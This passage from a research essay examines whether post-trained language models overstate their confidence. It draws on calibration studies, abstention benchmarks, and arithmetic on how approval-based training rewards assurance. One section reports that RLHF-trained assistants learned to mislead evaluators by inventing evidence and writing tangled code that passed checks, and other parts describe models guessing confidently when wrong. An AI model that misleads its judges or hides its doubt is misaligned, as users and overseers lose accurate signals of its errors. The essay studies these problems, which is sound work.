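Models differ in how much confidence they state when asked. Gemma 3 4B's is uniformly high, but o3's averaged 55% on HLE, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was close to calibrated on portraits. Many models did badly when researchers scored their stated confidence on HLE, on MMLU-Pro and in *ConfidenceBench*, because scoring a number afterwards doesn't change the model that produced it. The forecasting bots suggest that developers can get good probabilities from a system they build to be scored on them.

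The confidence that post-trained models state is best described as usually too high, most of all on questions that are too hard for them. This is probably also true of the confidence they express in prose without being asked, but there is less evidence for it. This weaker version of the premise is still a problem for a judge, because the answers a judge is least able to check tend to be the hard ones, where a model's stated confidence is least reliable.

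## Whether the gap between knowing and saying grows with model size

The fourth premise is that the gap between how well a model's internal and expressed confidence predict its errors widens as models grow. Testing this directly requires measuring both kinds of confidence in the same models at several sizes, which few studies have done. Most of those studies compare the two by ECE, which can fall with scale even if the gap is widening.

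### How rising accuracy hides the gap

ECE can fall simply because models have become more accurate, as the results on Humanity's Last Exam suggested. For example, an assistant that states 100% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. If a small version gets 50% of its answers right and a large one 90%, the ECE falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although both versions state the same confidence.

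The problem remains even if we subtract the ECE of the model's internal confidence from that of its stated confidence. Suppose that internal confidence is perfectly calibrated in both versions, and that its AUROC rises from 0.7 in the small version to 0.9 in the large one. The stated confidence never varies, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both. The gap then doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 when measured by AUROC but shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 when measured by ECE.

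The Brier score shows where the difference comes from. For a model with accuracy a, always stating 100% gives a Brier score of 1 − a, while calibrated internal confidence gives a(1 − a) − Var(confidence). The difference between them is

(1 − a) − [a(1 − a) − Var(confidence)] = (1 − a)² + Var(confidence)

The first term is the penalty for claiming too much on average, and it falls from 0.25 to 0.01 as accuracy, a, rises from 50% to 90%. The premise concerns the second term, which is the information the model has about individual answers but leaves out of its statements. This term can't exceed a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 to 0.09 over the same range, because a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to flag. AUROC avoids this limit by comparing right answers with wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. Neither of the two main comparisons across model sizes reports the AUROC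 of both signals.

### Six models in two sizes

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and assistant versions of six open models, a small and a large one from each of three families, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It also tests the assistants with and without the chat template, the layout that separates the user's text from the assistant's.

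For the probabilities of the answer letters, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 in the base models, 0.193 in the assistants without the chat template and 0.220 in the assistants with it. Post-training itself therefore caused most of the increase, and the chat template added a little.

In every family, the larger assistant had the lower ECE. For Gemma 3, nearly all of this improvement reflects higher accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter assistant got 41.9% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.421, while the 27-billion-parameter one got 25.5% wrong and had an ECE of 0.245. These are roughly the values that a model would get by putting almost 100% on whichever letter it chose. (The paper describes this ECE as covering all four options, but the small Gemma's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that, so the figures seem to cover only the chosen answers.)

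The second experiment avoids the problem. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and measured the model's confidence in it. They used three measures: P(True), a percentage the model stated, and its choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". One in four of these answers is right whatever the size of the model, so a model that always states 100% has an ECE of 0.75 even if it becomes more accurate.

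Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' figures can be used to calculate how the gap changes with model size, although they did not use them for this themselves. P(True) can serve as a measure of internal confidence. For the small Llama assistant in chat format, the ECE was 0.513 for the stated percentages and 0.233 for P(True), a difference of 0.28. The table gives this difference for the small and the large model in each family, first in ordinary chat format and then under other conditions.

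| ECE of stated confidence minus ECE of P(True) | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Qwen3, 4B to 30B | Gemma 3, 4B to 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in chat format, percentages | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.44 to 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| Assistant in chat format, phrases | 0.21 to 0.34 | 0.33 to 0.37 | −0.11 to 0.14 |
| Assistant in chat format, percentages, answer attributed to the user | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.25 to 0.18 | 0.19 to 0.17 |
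| Assistant without chat format, percentages | 0.37 to 0.14 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Base model, percentages | 0.16 to 0.15 | 0.29 to 0.27 | 0.43 to 0.48 |

In ordinary chat format, the difference grows with size in all three families, whether the models state confidence as percentages or phrases. P(True) becomes better calibrated in every family, while the stated percentages improve less in Llama and Gemma and get slightly worse in Qwen. The fourth premise predicts this pattern. In the base models, the difference changes little with size.

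However, the pattern does not hold across prompt formats. Without the chat template, the difference falls by more than half in Llama, barely changes in Qwen and grows only in Gemma. Because the effect of size depends on the prompt format, it can't be due only to larger models having more information than they express.

### Confidence in an answer the model takes as its own

Part of the explanation may be what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. They showed models the same answers once in the model's own earlier message and once in the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases.

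Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The researchers found the same bias toward the model's own answers on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also stated confidence 11.2 percentage points higher for answers presented as its own.

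Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, because otherwise it would have given a different one. That would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in this experiment the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer.

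In Qwen and Gemma, the growth of the gap depended on this bias. When the same answers came from the user, the difference between the two ECEs shrank with size in both families and grew only in Llama. Attributing the answers to the model instead raised the stated percentages by 20 points in the small Qwen model and 35 in the large one, and by 12 and 32 points in the Gemma models. Its effect on P(True) was smaller in the larger model of every family.

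Larger models do not generally favor their own answers more than smaller models do. In Llama, the effect on percentages fell with size from 8 points to about 2. Across nine comparisons between a small and a large model on the other three question sets, the effect grew in four and shrank in five.

The calculation from these results is suggestive at best. Two sizes per family are too few to distinguish a trend from the quirks of one model. The gap grew most in Gemma because the small model's P(True) was almost as badly calibrated as its stated confidence, so the gap was small to begin with. The experiment also includes answers that the model would never have chosen. In ordinary use, an assistant rates only the answer it gives, and its ratings of wrong options inserted into its message may not predict how well it does that.

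One weakness of the scoring is that ECE over all four options depends mainly on how far average confidence exceeds 25%, so a model that stated 25% every time would score perfectly without indicating which option was correct. The recorded percentages were also not quite what the models would have written. To correct for the models' general preference for some labels over others, the researchers used the percentage whose probability increased most when the model was given the question instead of a neutral prompt.

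### The link between stated and internal confidence

Zhang and colleagues studied 30 models covering a wider range of sizes, although most have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They measured whether a model's stated confidence rises and falls with its internal confidence from one question to the next. On eight classification tasks, each model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Its internal confidence was the probability it gave to that option. The average correlation between stated and internal confidence was only 0.135.

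The correlation rose with size in the base models but stayed flat or fell in the assistants. It looks as if post-training cancelled a benefit of scale, which would strongly support the fourth premise.

Internal confidence and stated confidence can be correlated only if both vary. Smaller base models often gave ratings of 8 or 10 whatever the question, so their ratings could not follow their internal confidence. Larger base models used more of the scale. In the larger assistants, internal confidence varied little because the probabilities of the chosen options were often close to 1. A falling correlation in assistants is therefore partly due to a change in these probabilities, and doesn't mean that the models became worse at putting their doubts into words.

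The assistants' internal confidence averaged 0.875, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 in the base models, but the assistants were no more accurate on these tasks. Their internal confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.286, practically the same as that of their stated confidence. In the base models, internal confidence had an ECE of about 0.13 to 0.14, which was 0.05 to 0.06 lower than that of stated confidence. By this measure, the base models had the larger gap, and the assistants had almost none because their internal and stated confidence were both far too high.

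A correlation between stated and internal confidence also doesn't show whether either is accurate. The models did badly on a task that required them to pick the humorous misspelling of a film title or an artist's name, but their stated and internal confidence agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both may have depended on how familiar the spelling looked.

Some of the rise in base models could also be an effect of task difficulty rather than size. All the models faced the same tasks, which are easier for larger models, and the correlation tended to be higher on easier tasks. The evidence for that tendency was weak, however. It held in 20 of 29 models, and the average effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

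Two of the study's other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training breaks the link between internal uncertainty and stated confidence. On TriviaQA, where models answer freely, the researchers measured internal uncertainty by how much five sampled answers differed in meaning. Stated confidence followed this measure more closely in the assistant than in the base model in nine of ten pairs. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was 0.26 in the base model and 0.59 in the assistant. Among the assistants, the correlation again did not rise with size. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, had the highest correlation, while Mixtral 8x7B, the largest, had 0.33.

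Zhang and colleagues also ran a regression over 363 combinations of model, task and prompt. After controlling for the task, the model family, accuracy and the average and spread of both scores, larger models had a stronger correlation, by about 0.011 per additional billion parameters. This is compatible with the flat trend in assistants, because the regression pools assistants with base models and holds the saturation of their probabilities constant. It suggests that size is not what weakens the link. Zhang and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational and can't identify which changes in training produced these distributions.

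Even when the link is weak, stated confidence carries some information. In a small additional test, the researchers sampled 16 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, raised this to 78.3%.

### Declining to answer as a second test

Abstention is a test closer to ordinary use, because users seldom ask for a percentage but do see whether an assistant answers or declines. The largest comparison is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software, and the models can't search for the answers. In the prompt, models are told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

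A grading model then sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The benchmark has three main measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, rather than abstentions, among the questions the model failed to get right. A model that always guesses has a rate close to 100%, whether its accuracy is 20% or 90%. Higher accuracy therefore does not automatically lower the hallucination rate, although it does automatically lower the ECE of an overconfident model.

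But a model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining questions indiscriminately. One that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with size among models with published weights, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' announcement of the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which had a better net score than larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

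The same thing happened between generations of closed models. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 53% accuracy in late 2025, 14 points above the previous best. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The newer model could answer many more questions, but it was no more likely to decline to answer the ones it could not get right.

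Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These two numbers are enough to estimate its hallucination rate:

- Wrong answers: 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions
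- Questions it failed to get right: 100 − 79 = 21%
- Hallucination rate: 12 / 21, or about 57%

Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% (11 / 21.5, if accuracy was 78.5% and the net score 67.5) to 63% (13 / 20.5, if they were 79.5% and 66.5). So the most accurate model on the list gave a wrong answer to at least half of the questions it failed, even though the prompt told it not to.

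Model size evidently does not determine the ranking by hallucination rate. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates on the list, at 4% each, but LFM3-1.7B is third at 8% with only 1.7 billion parameters.

Despite these figures, an answer from Fable 5.2 deserves more trust than one from the tiny model, because Fable is right more often. Of Fable's answers that the grader marked right or wrong, about 87% (79 in 91) were right. A model of 1.7 billion parameters probably knows few of these facts. If it got 5% of the questions right and 8% of the rest wrong, only about 40% of its answers would be right. But Fable's high hallucination rate shows that its mistakes seldom come with a warning, and a judge who can't check the answers needs help finding those mistakes.

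Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because it is calculated only over that model's own failures. The questions the most accurate model still fails are the hardest ones, and some of these may be hard because a false answer looks plausible. Its rate could then be higher than a weaker model's even if both were equally good at recognizing doubt.

### A newer model that abstains less

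Comparing two successive models from one developer avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports the Mythos version's results on the public part of the same benchmark. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error.

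An unchanged net score means that right and wrong answers increased by about the same amount. If the two models knew the same facts, the newer one was right about half of the time when it answered questions that the older one had declined. The score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so guessing at even odds did not lower the newer model's score. The older model had marked these uncertain questions by declining them, and readers of the newer model's answers lost that warning. If the newer model also knew more, its additional guesses were right less than half of the time.

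The results Anthropic reported for Opus 5 fit the same pattern, as do those for Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked first in accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 15th on avoiding hallucinations.

None of these tests measures internal confidence, so they show only one side of the gap. To support the fourth premise, their results have to be combined with the evidence on the first, which shows that more capable models tend to be somewhat better at ranking their own right answers above their wrong ones. If these models don't also get better at declining when they are likely to be wrong, the gap must grow. This inference is reasonable, but the two sets of evidence come from different models and different questions. The abstention rate also doesn't show how well a model chooses which questions to decline. To measure that, researchers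 would have to make the model answer the declined questions too and see how many it gets right.

### Size or training recipe

Much of the variation in expressed confidence follows the developer more closely than model size. The Decoder reports a hallucination rate of 88% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first results from Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were both 39% accurate, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude models had the three lowest rates, and the lowest was 26%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right.

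Google's best model had a rate of 88% in late 2025, and two of its models had a rate of 4% about a year later. Removing easy questions can hardly explain the drop, since most models had answered those questions correctly, so the questions contributed few failures. Artificial Analysis does not say what Google did differently, and the newer models may also differ in size. But years of growth in model size had produced no comparable drop, and such an abrupt change looks like the result of a decision about training. The rate alone can't show whether these models decline the right questions.

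The gap can also differ considerably between models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues compared successive versions of base models. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the correlation between stated and internal confidence rose from 0.06 to 0.13, and the 8-billion-parameter model's stated scores became more varied. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, and the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter model's stated scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 on the ten-point scale. These changes are as large as many differences between small and large models, and they appeared before any post-training.

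The best evidence that size itself has an effect is the saturation of probabilities. Developers presumably post-train the small and large models within a family in similar ways, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the larger assistants' probabilities were closer to 1. Some of that increase is justified, because the larger models are right more often. Size could also matter indirectly, if developers train their largest models for longer or on harder tasks. Comparing only finished products would then show a trend with size but not its cause.

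The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Making a model larger improves its accuracy, and often how informative its internal confidence is, but does not reliably improve what it expresses about its errors. The gap will therefore tend to widen unless developers intervene. The evidence doesn't show that growth itself makes models express less doubt, and differences between developers suggest that the gap can be avoided as models grow.

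A cleaner test would start with base models of several sizes and the same pretraining data, like the four that Anthropic used in 2022. Researchers would post-train each on the same examples, with the same reward model and for the same number of steps. They would also train a second set of assistants by imitation alone, to separate the effect of rewarding approval from the effect of post-training in general.

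Every assistant would then answer questions in the ordinary chat format. For each answer, the researchers would record the internal confidence and the stated percentage, and have readers judge how sure the unprompted text sounds. They would compare these three signals by AUROC. Since the same questions are easier for a larger model, they would also give each model a mix of easy and hard questions on which its overall accuracy is about 50%.

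If the fourth premise is right, the AUROC of internal confidence should exceed that of expressed confidence by a wider margin as models get larger. If this happened only in the assistants trained on approval, the reward would probably be the cause. If it happened equally in those trained by imitation, something else would have to explain it, perhaps the confident tone of the training examples.

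## Why training on approval rewards sounding sure

The fifth premise is that approval-based training rewards expressed confidence rather than the information behind it. A judge who likes bluster can cause this, but so can a judge who dislikes errors and misses enough of them. Simple arithmetic shows how many the judge has to miss.

### When assurance pays

Suppose an assistant has an answer that is right with probability p, and can either state it as fact or hedge it. If the answer is wrong, the judge notices with probability d. An answer stated as fact gets a reward of 0 if the judge notices an error and 1 otherwise. A hedged answer gets a fixed reward h between 0 and 1, because it is less useful than a right answer stated as fact but less harmful than a wrong answer stated as fact.

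The chance of an error that the judge notices is (1 − p)d, so an assured answer earns 1 − (1 − p)d on average. Stating the answer as fact pays when

1 − (1 − p)d > h, which is the same as p > 1 − (1 − h)/d.

With h = 0.7, the assistant's best policy depends on the judge as follows.

| Chance that the judge notices an error (d) | The assistant should hedge when p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
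| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 or less | never |

Suppose a hedged answer wins approval 70% of the time. If the judge notices every error, hedging wins more approval only when the answer is less than 70% likely to be right, so readers can infer that from a hedge. If the judge notices only half of the errors, answers that are 40% to 70% likely to be right also win more approval when stated plainly. If the judge notices only 30% of errors, even a plainly stated answer that is certainly wrong wins approval 70% of the time, as often as a hedged one.

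Once the share of errors that judges catch, d, falls to 1 − h or below, where h is the reward for a hedged answer, the assistant's chance of being right, p, no longer affects which wording earns the most reward. An answer with a 5% chance of being right gets the same assured wording as one with a 95% chance. The assistant's hidden states may still distinguish the two, as the second premise holds, but expressing the difference earns no extra reward. The cut-off depends on how much judges value a hedge. If a hedged answer earned only 0.5, hedging would never earn more than sounding sure once judges missed half of the errors.

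The chance of noticing an error also varies between questions, and it is probably lowest on the hard ones. Suppose p and d are both 0.9 on an easy question, p is 0.5 and d is 0.8 on a medium one, and both are 0.3 on a hard one. Assured answers then earn 0.91, 0.60 and 0.79 respectively. If h is 0.7, the assistant earns the most approval by hedging only on the medium question and stating its answer to the hard one as fact, although that answer is wrong 70% of the time.

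Real judges also reject some right answers. If they do so with probability f, an assured answer earns

(1 − d) + p(d − f).

Approval then rises with p only to the extent that d exceeds f. A judge who is guessing rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the assistant's reward is the same at every p.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The fixed value of h is the least realistic part of the calculation. A more realistic judge might give a hedged answer 0.8 if they find nothing wrong with it and 0.6 if they notice an error, because the assistant gave fair warning. Hedging then scores higher on average when the chance of a noticed error, (1 − p)d, is above 25%. That chance cannot exceed 25% if the judge notices a quarter of errors or fewer, so the result still holds with a different cut-off. If the judge marks down the hedge and gives no credit for the warning, hedging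 never scores higher.

Harsher penalties make more difference. If a noticed error costs the assistant 2 points instead of earning 0, then with d = 0.3 and h = 0.7 the assistant should hedge when its confidence is below 67%, almost as if the judge noticed every error and scored it 0. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for a low chance of getting caught, until d falls to 0.1 and hedging again never earns more. But developers have to know d to choose the right penalty, and they have little way of measuring it on questions that judges can't check. The standard recipe also has no obvious place for a penalty. The judge only picks the better of two answers, so an answer with a bad error can do no worse than lose the comparison.

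The calculation also treats each answer as a one-time encounter. People who take advice from the same person for years later discover some of the errors they missed, and trust the adviser less. If half of the missed errors were discovered later and still counted against the assistant, a d of 0.3 would effectively rise to 0.65, and hedging would be the better strategy below 54%. Annotators who compare two answers and move on to the next pair don't make this correction.

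### What reward models prefer

During training, a reward model usually takes the judge's place. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They used about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer of each pair is known to be better. They began each question with an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10 and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers. They drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, so the scores carried no information about the answers.

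The researchers compared two copies of each answer, one with a high score and one with a low score. They also gave the better answer of each pair a low score and the worse one a high score. The table shows the results for two reward models and for Tulu 2 7B, an assistant trained by DPO. Such an assistant can act as a reward model because the change in an answer's probability during training implies a reward for that answer.

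| Share of comparisons in which the model prefers | ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B reward model | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the worse answer, with no scores added | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| a high score on the same better answer | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| a high score on the same worse answer | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| the worse answer with a high score over the better one with a low score | 59% | 52% | 36% |

All 15 models that Leng and colleagues tested favored high confidence scores even on the worse answers, in between 55% and 94% of comparisons. This is a problem because a low score on those answers would have been a fair warning. Favoring a high score on a good answer is reasonable, since a score of 2 out of 10 would be misleading there.

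Reward models' preference for high confidence scores depends partly on the instruction to rate confidence. Without it, ArmoRM preferred the high score on the worse answer only 53% of the time, and StableLM 2 12B Chat preferred the low score. The Llama 3 reward model still preferred the high score in 87% of cases. RewardBench's worse answers are also not always false, because they may be judged worse for their length or tone. A numerical score at the end of an answer is unusual text, so reward models may score it differently from a phrase like "I think".

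### What training on those rewards does

Leng and colleagues then trained two assistants, based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, that had so far learned only by imitating examples. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for adjusting an assistant towards higher scores from a reward model. One version of the training used ordinary prompts. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high confidence scores could directly affect the scores the assistant learned to give. Two further versions used the remedies described below.

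The team tested every version on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning. With two assistants, that makes 24 combinations, which the table averages. The last column adds accuracy and ECE to give a rough upper estimate of average stated confidence, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.7% | 0.378 | 0.560 | 94.5% |
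| PPO, ordinary prompts | 59.4% | 0.362 | 0.555 | 95.6% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 59.2% | 0.388 | 0.533 | 98.0% |
| The same, with a retrained reward model | 59.9% | 0.307 | 0.562 | 90.7% |
| The same, with an adjusted reward | 59.7% | 0.298 | 0.563 | 89.5% |

Leng and colleagues report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than imitation alone, but ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 combinations, and average ECE fell because accuracy had improved. Estimated stated confidence rose in all 24, though by only about one point on average, because the assistants already stated very high confidence before any reward.

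The change was larger when the training prompts asked for confidence scores. After this training, Llama 3 without written reasoning stated about 99.7% confidence on average but was right 54% of the time. Its average AUROC fell from 0.551 to 0.506, so its scores were little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The approval calculation predicts this result when the judge's reward hardly depends on whether the confidence is justified.

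One of the remedies retrains the reward model. For each pair of answers, the researchers made four versions, combining the better and the worse answer with a high and a low score. They then minimized

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward and σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. This pays for high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. After the change, the Llama 3 reward model preferred the high score on a worse answer in 38% of comparisons instead of 94%. Its choices between answers without scores hardly changed.

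The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. The algorithm removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains the reward r̂ for the rest, and compares it with a running average Δ of recent rewards. The assistant receives

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and an answer earns 1.5, stating full confidence raises the reward to 2 and stating none lowers it to 1. If the answer earns 0.5, full confidence brings the reward down to 0 and no confidence raises it to 1. Because the adjustment is linear in s, the most profitable statement is always one of the two extremes, and an assistant that believes it is 60% likely to do well gains nothing by saying 60%.

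Both remedies lowered ECE while keeping accuracy and scores on tests of general conversation close to those of ordinary PPO. They improved discrimination less, with an average AUROC of 0.562 for the retrained reward model and 0.563 for the adjusted reward, compared with 0.560 after imitation alone. The remedies therefore mainly lowered stated confidence.

Neither remedy requires known correct answers, which makes both easier to use but also limits them. They tie confidence to the answers that a reward model or its human judges prefer. If the judges approve of a wrong answer because they can't check it, the corrected reward will be higher when the assistant is confident in it.

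### What readers can tell from an explanation

Reward models learn from people's choices, so the premise also depends on how much people can tell from an assistant's text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions from MMLU and TriviaQA so that the assistants' internal confidence ranged roughly evenly from low to high.

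That internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates, based on ordinary explanations, had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. Readers therefore didn't get most of the information that the assistants' probabilities contained about which answers were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the assistants were right.

These figures limit d − f, the difference in how often a judge rejects wrong and right answers. Suppose that readers approve every answer they rate above some cut-off, and that higher ratings never mean a lower chance of being right. With an AUROC of 0.6, the approval rate for right answers can then be at most 20 percentage points higher than the rate for wrong ones, wherever the cut-off is. An assistant that went from always wrong to always right would therefore gain at most 20 points of approval from these readers, and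 a change of tone could easily raise its approval rate by more than that.

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the assistants write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none. "I am not sure" sharply lowered readers' estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised those estimates but didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the assistant only stated how sure it was.

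The readers had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they could disagree with the assistant's answer but did so only 18% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the assistant was right in 39%.

When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the assistant's internal confidence, readers gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers could use information about the assistant's confidence, but its ordinary explanations didn't convey it.

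The people in this experiment estimated whether answers were right but did not say which answers they liked. A judge might approve of an assistant that admits doubt, even while believing its answer less. The experiment shows that people believe a hedged answer less, but it is an assumption that they also approve of it less. Kalai and colleagues found a hint of support for this assumption in WildBench, a test in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. They suggest that, under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented claims.

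### Whether training makes errors harder to notice

So far, d has been a fixed property of the judge. Training could also lower d if the assistant learns to make errors that judges overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They compared small assistants before and after approval-based training on two tasks.

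In the reading task, the assistant chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and could consult the story. The reward came either from a model trained on human judgments of similar arguments or from a general model trained on people's preferences between chatbots. In the programming task, computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The assistant was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked.

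Training raised evaluators' approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 points but barely made the outputs more correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators noticed and the threshold below which an assistant should hedge in the approval calculation, with h = 0.7. The assistants in the experiment had no option to hedge.

| Task | Errors noticed before | Errors noticed after | Hedge below, before | Hedge below, after |
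|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | 59% | 35% | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Reading, general reward model | 53% | 30% | 0.44 | never |
| Programming | 70% | 52% | 0.57 | 0.42 |

In the reading task, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the other, where guessing would have given 50%. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues found that the trained assistants invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the programmers' tests.

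This result has turned out to be weak evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the story. The assistant was given only the beginning during training, which in 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to answer the question. The assistant therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have identified correct answers anyway. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained assistant gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

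They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the assistant reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story. In the original set-up, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, but this did not happen in either of the new runs. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

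*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that the limited information was realistic because people in a hurry can't check a long document either. Both sides have a point. A reward model that never sees the story has a d − f near zero by construction, so training improved persuasion because nothing else could earn reward. Once the reward model could compare answers with the story, correct answers earned reward. Together, the two experiments support the claim that the judge's ability to check answers determines what a model learns from approval, but they don't show how well judges can check answers when commercial assistants are trained.

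Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from user feedback. Evidently, even feedback from users who return day after day doesn't always supply the long-term correction that annotators lack.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

An assistant could also learn to sound sure without any human judge. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that mark answers right or wrong. In the approval calculation, grading against an answer key catches every error, so d = 1, and "I don't know" earns no points, so h = 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench (a test of software repair), gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers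 who choose their training methods by these scores will tend to get models that guess. This is an argument about incentives, which Kalai and colleagues did not test by training models.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The proposal relies on a grader who notices mistakes. If the grader marks half of the wrong answers as right, the 90% target has the effect of an 80% one, by the earlier formula with t in place of h. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that when language models do the grading, they may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct.

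Reinforcement learning on checkable answers builds the same incentive into training itself, since "I don't know" fails the check. The algorithms themselves may also inflate a model's probabilities. Xie and colleagues argue that they push a response towards near-certainty even if its reward is only slightly better than the alternatives. This would happen whether the reward came from a person or a program, so the effect isn't specific to training on approval.

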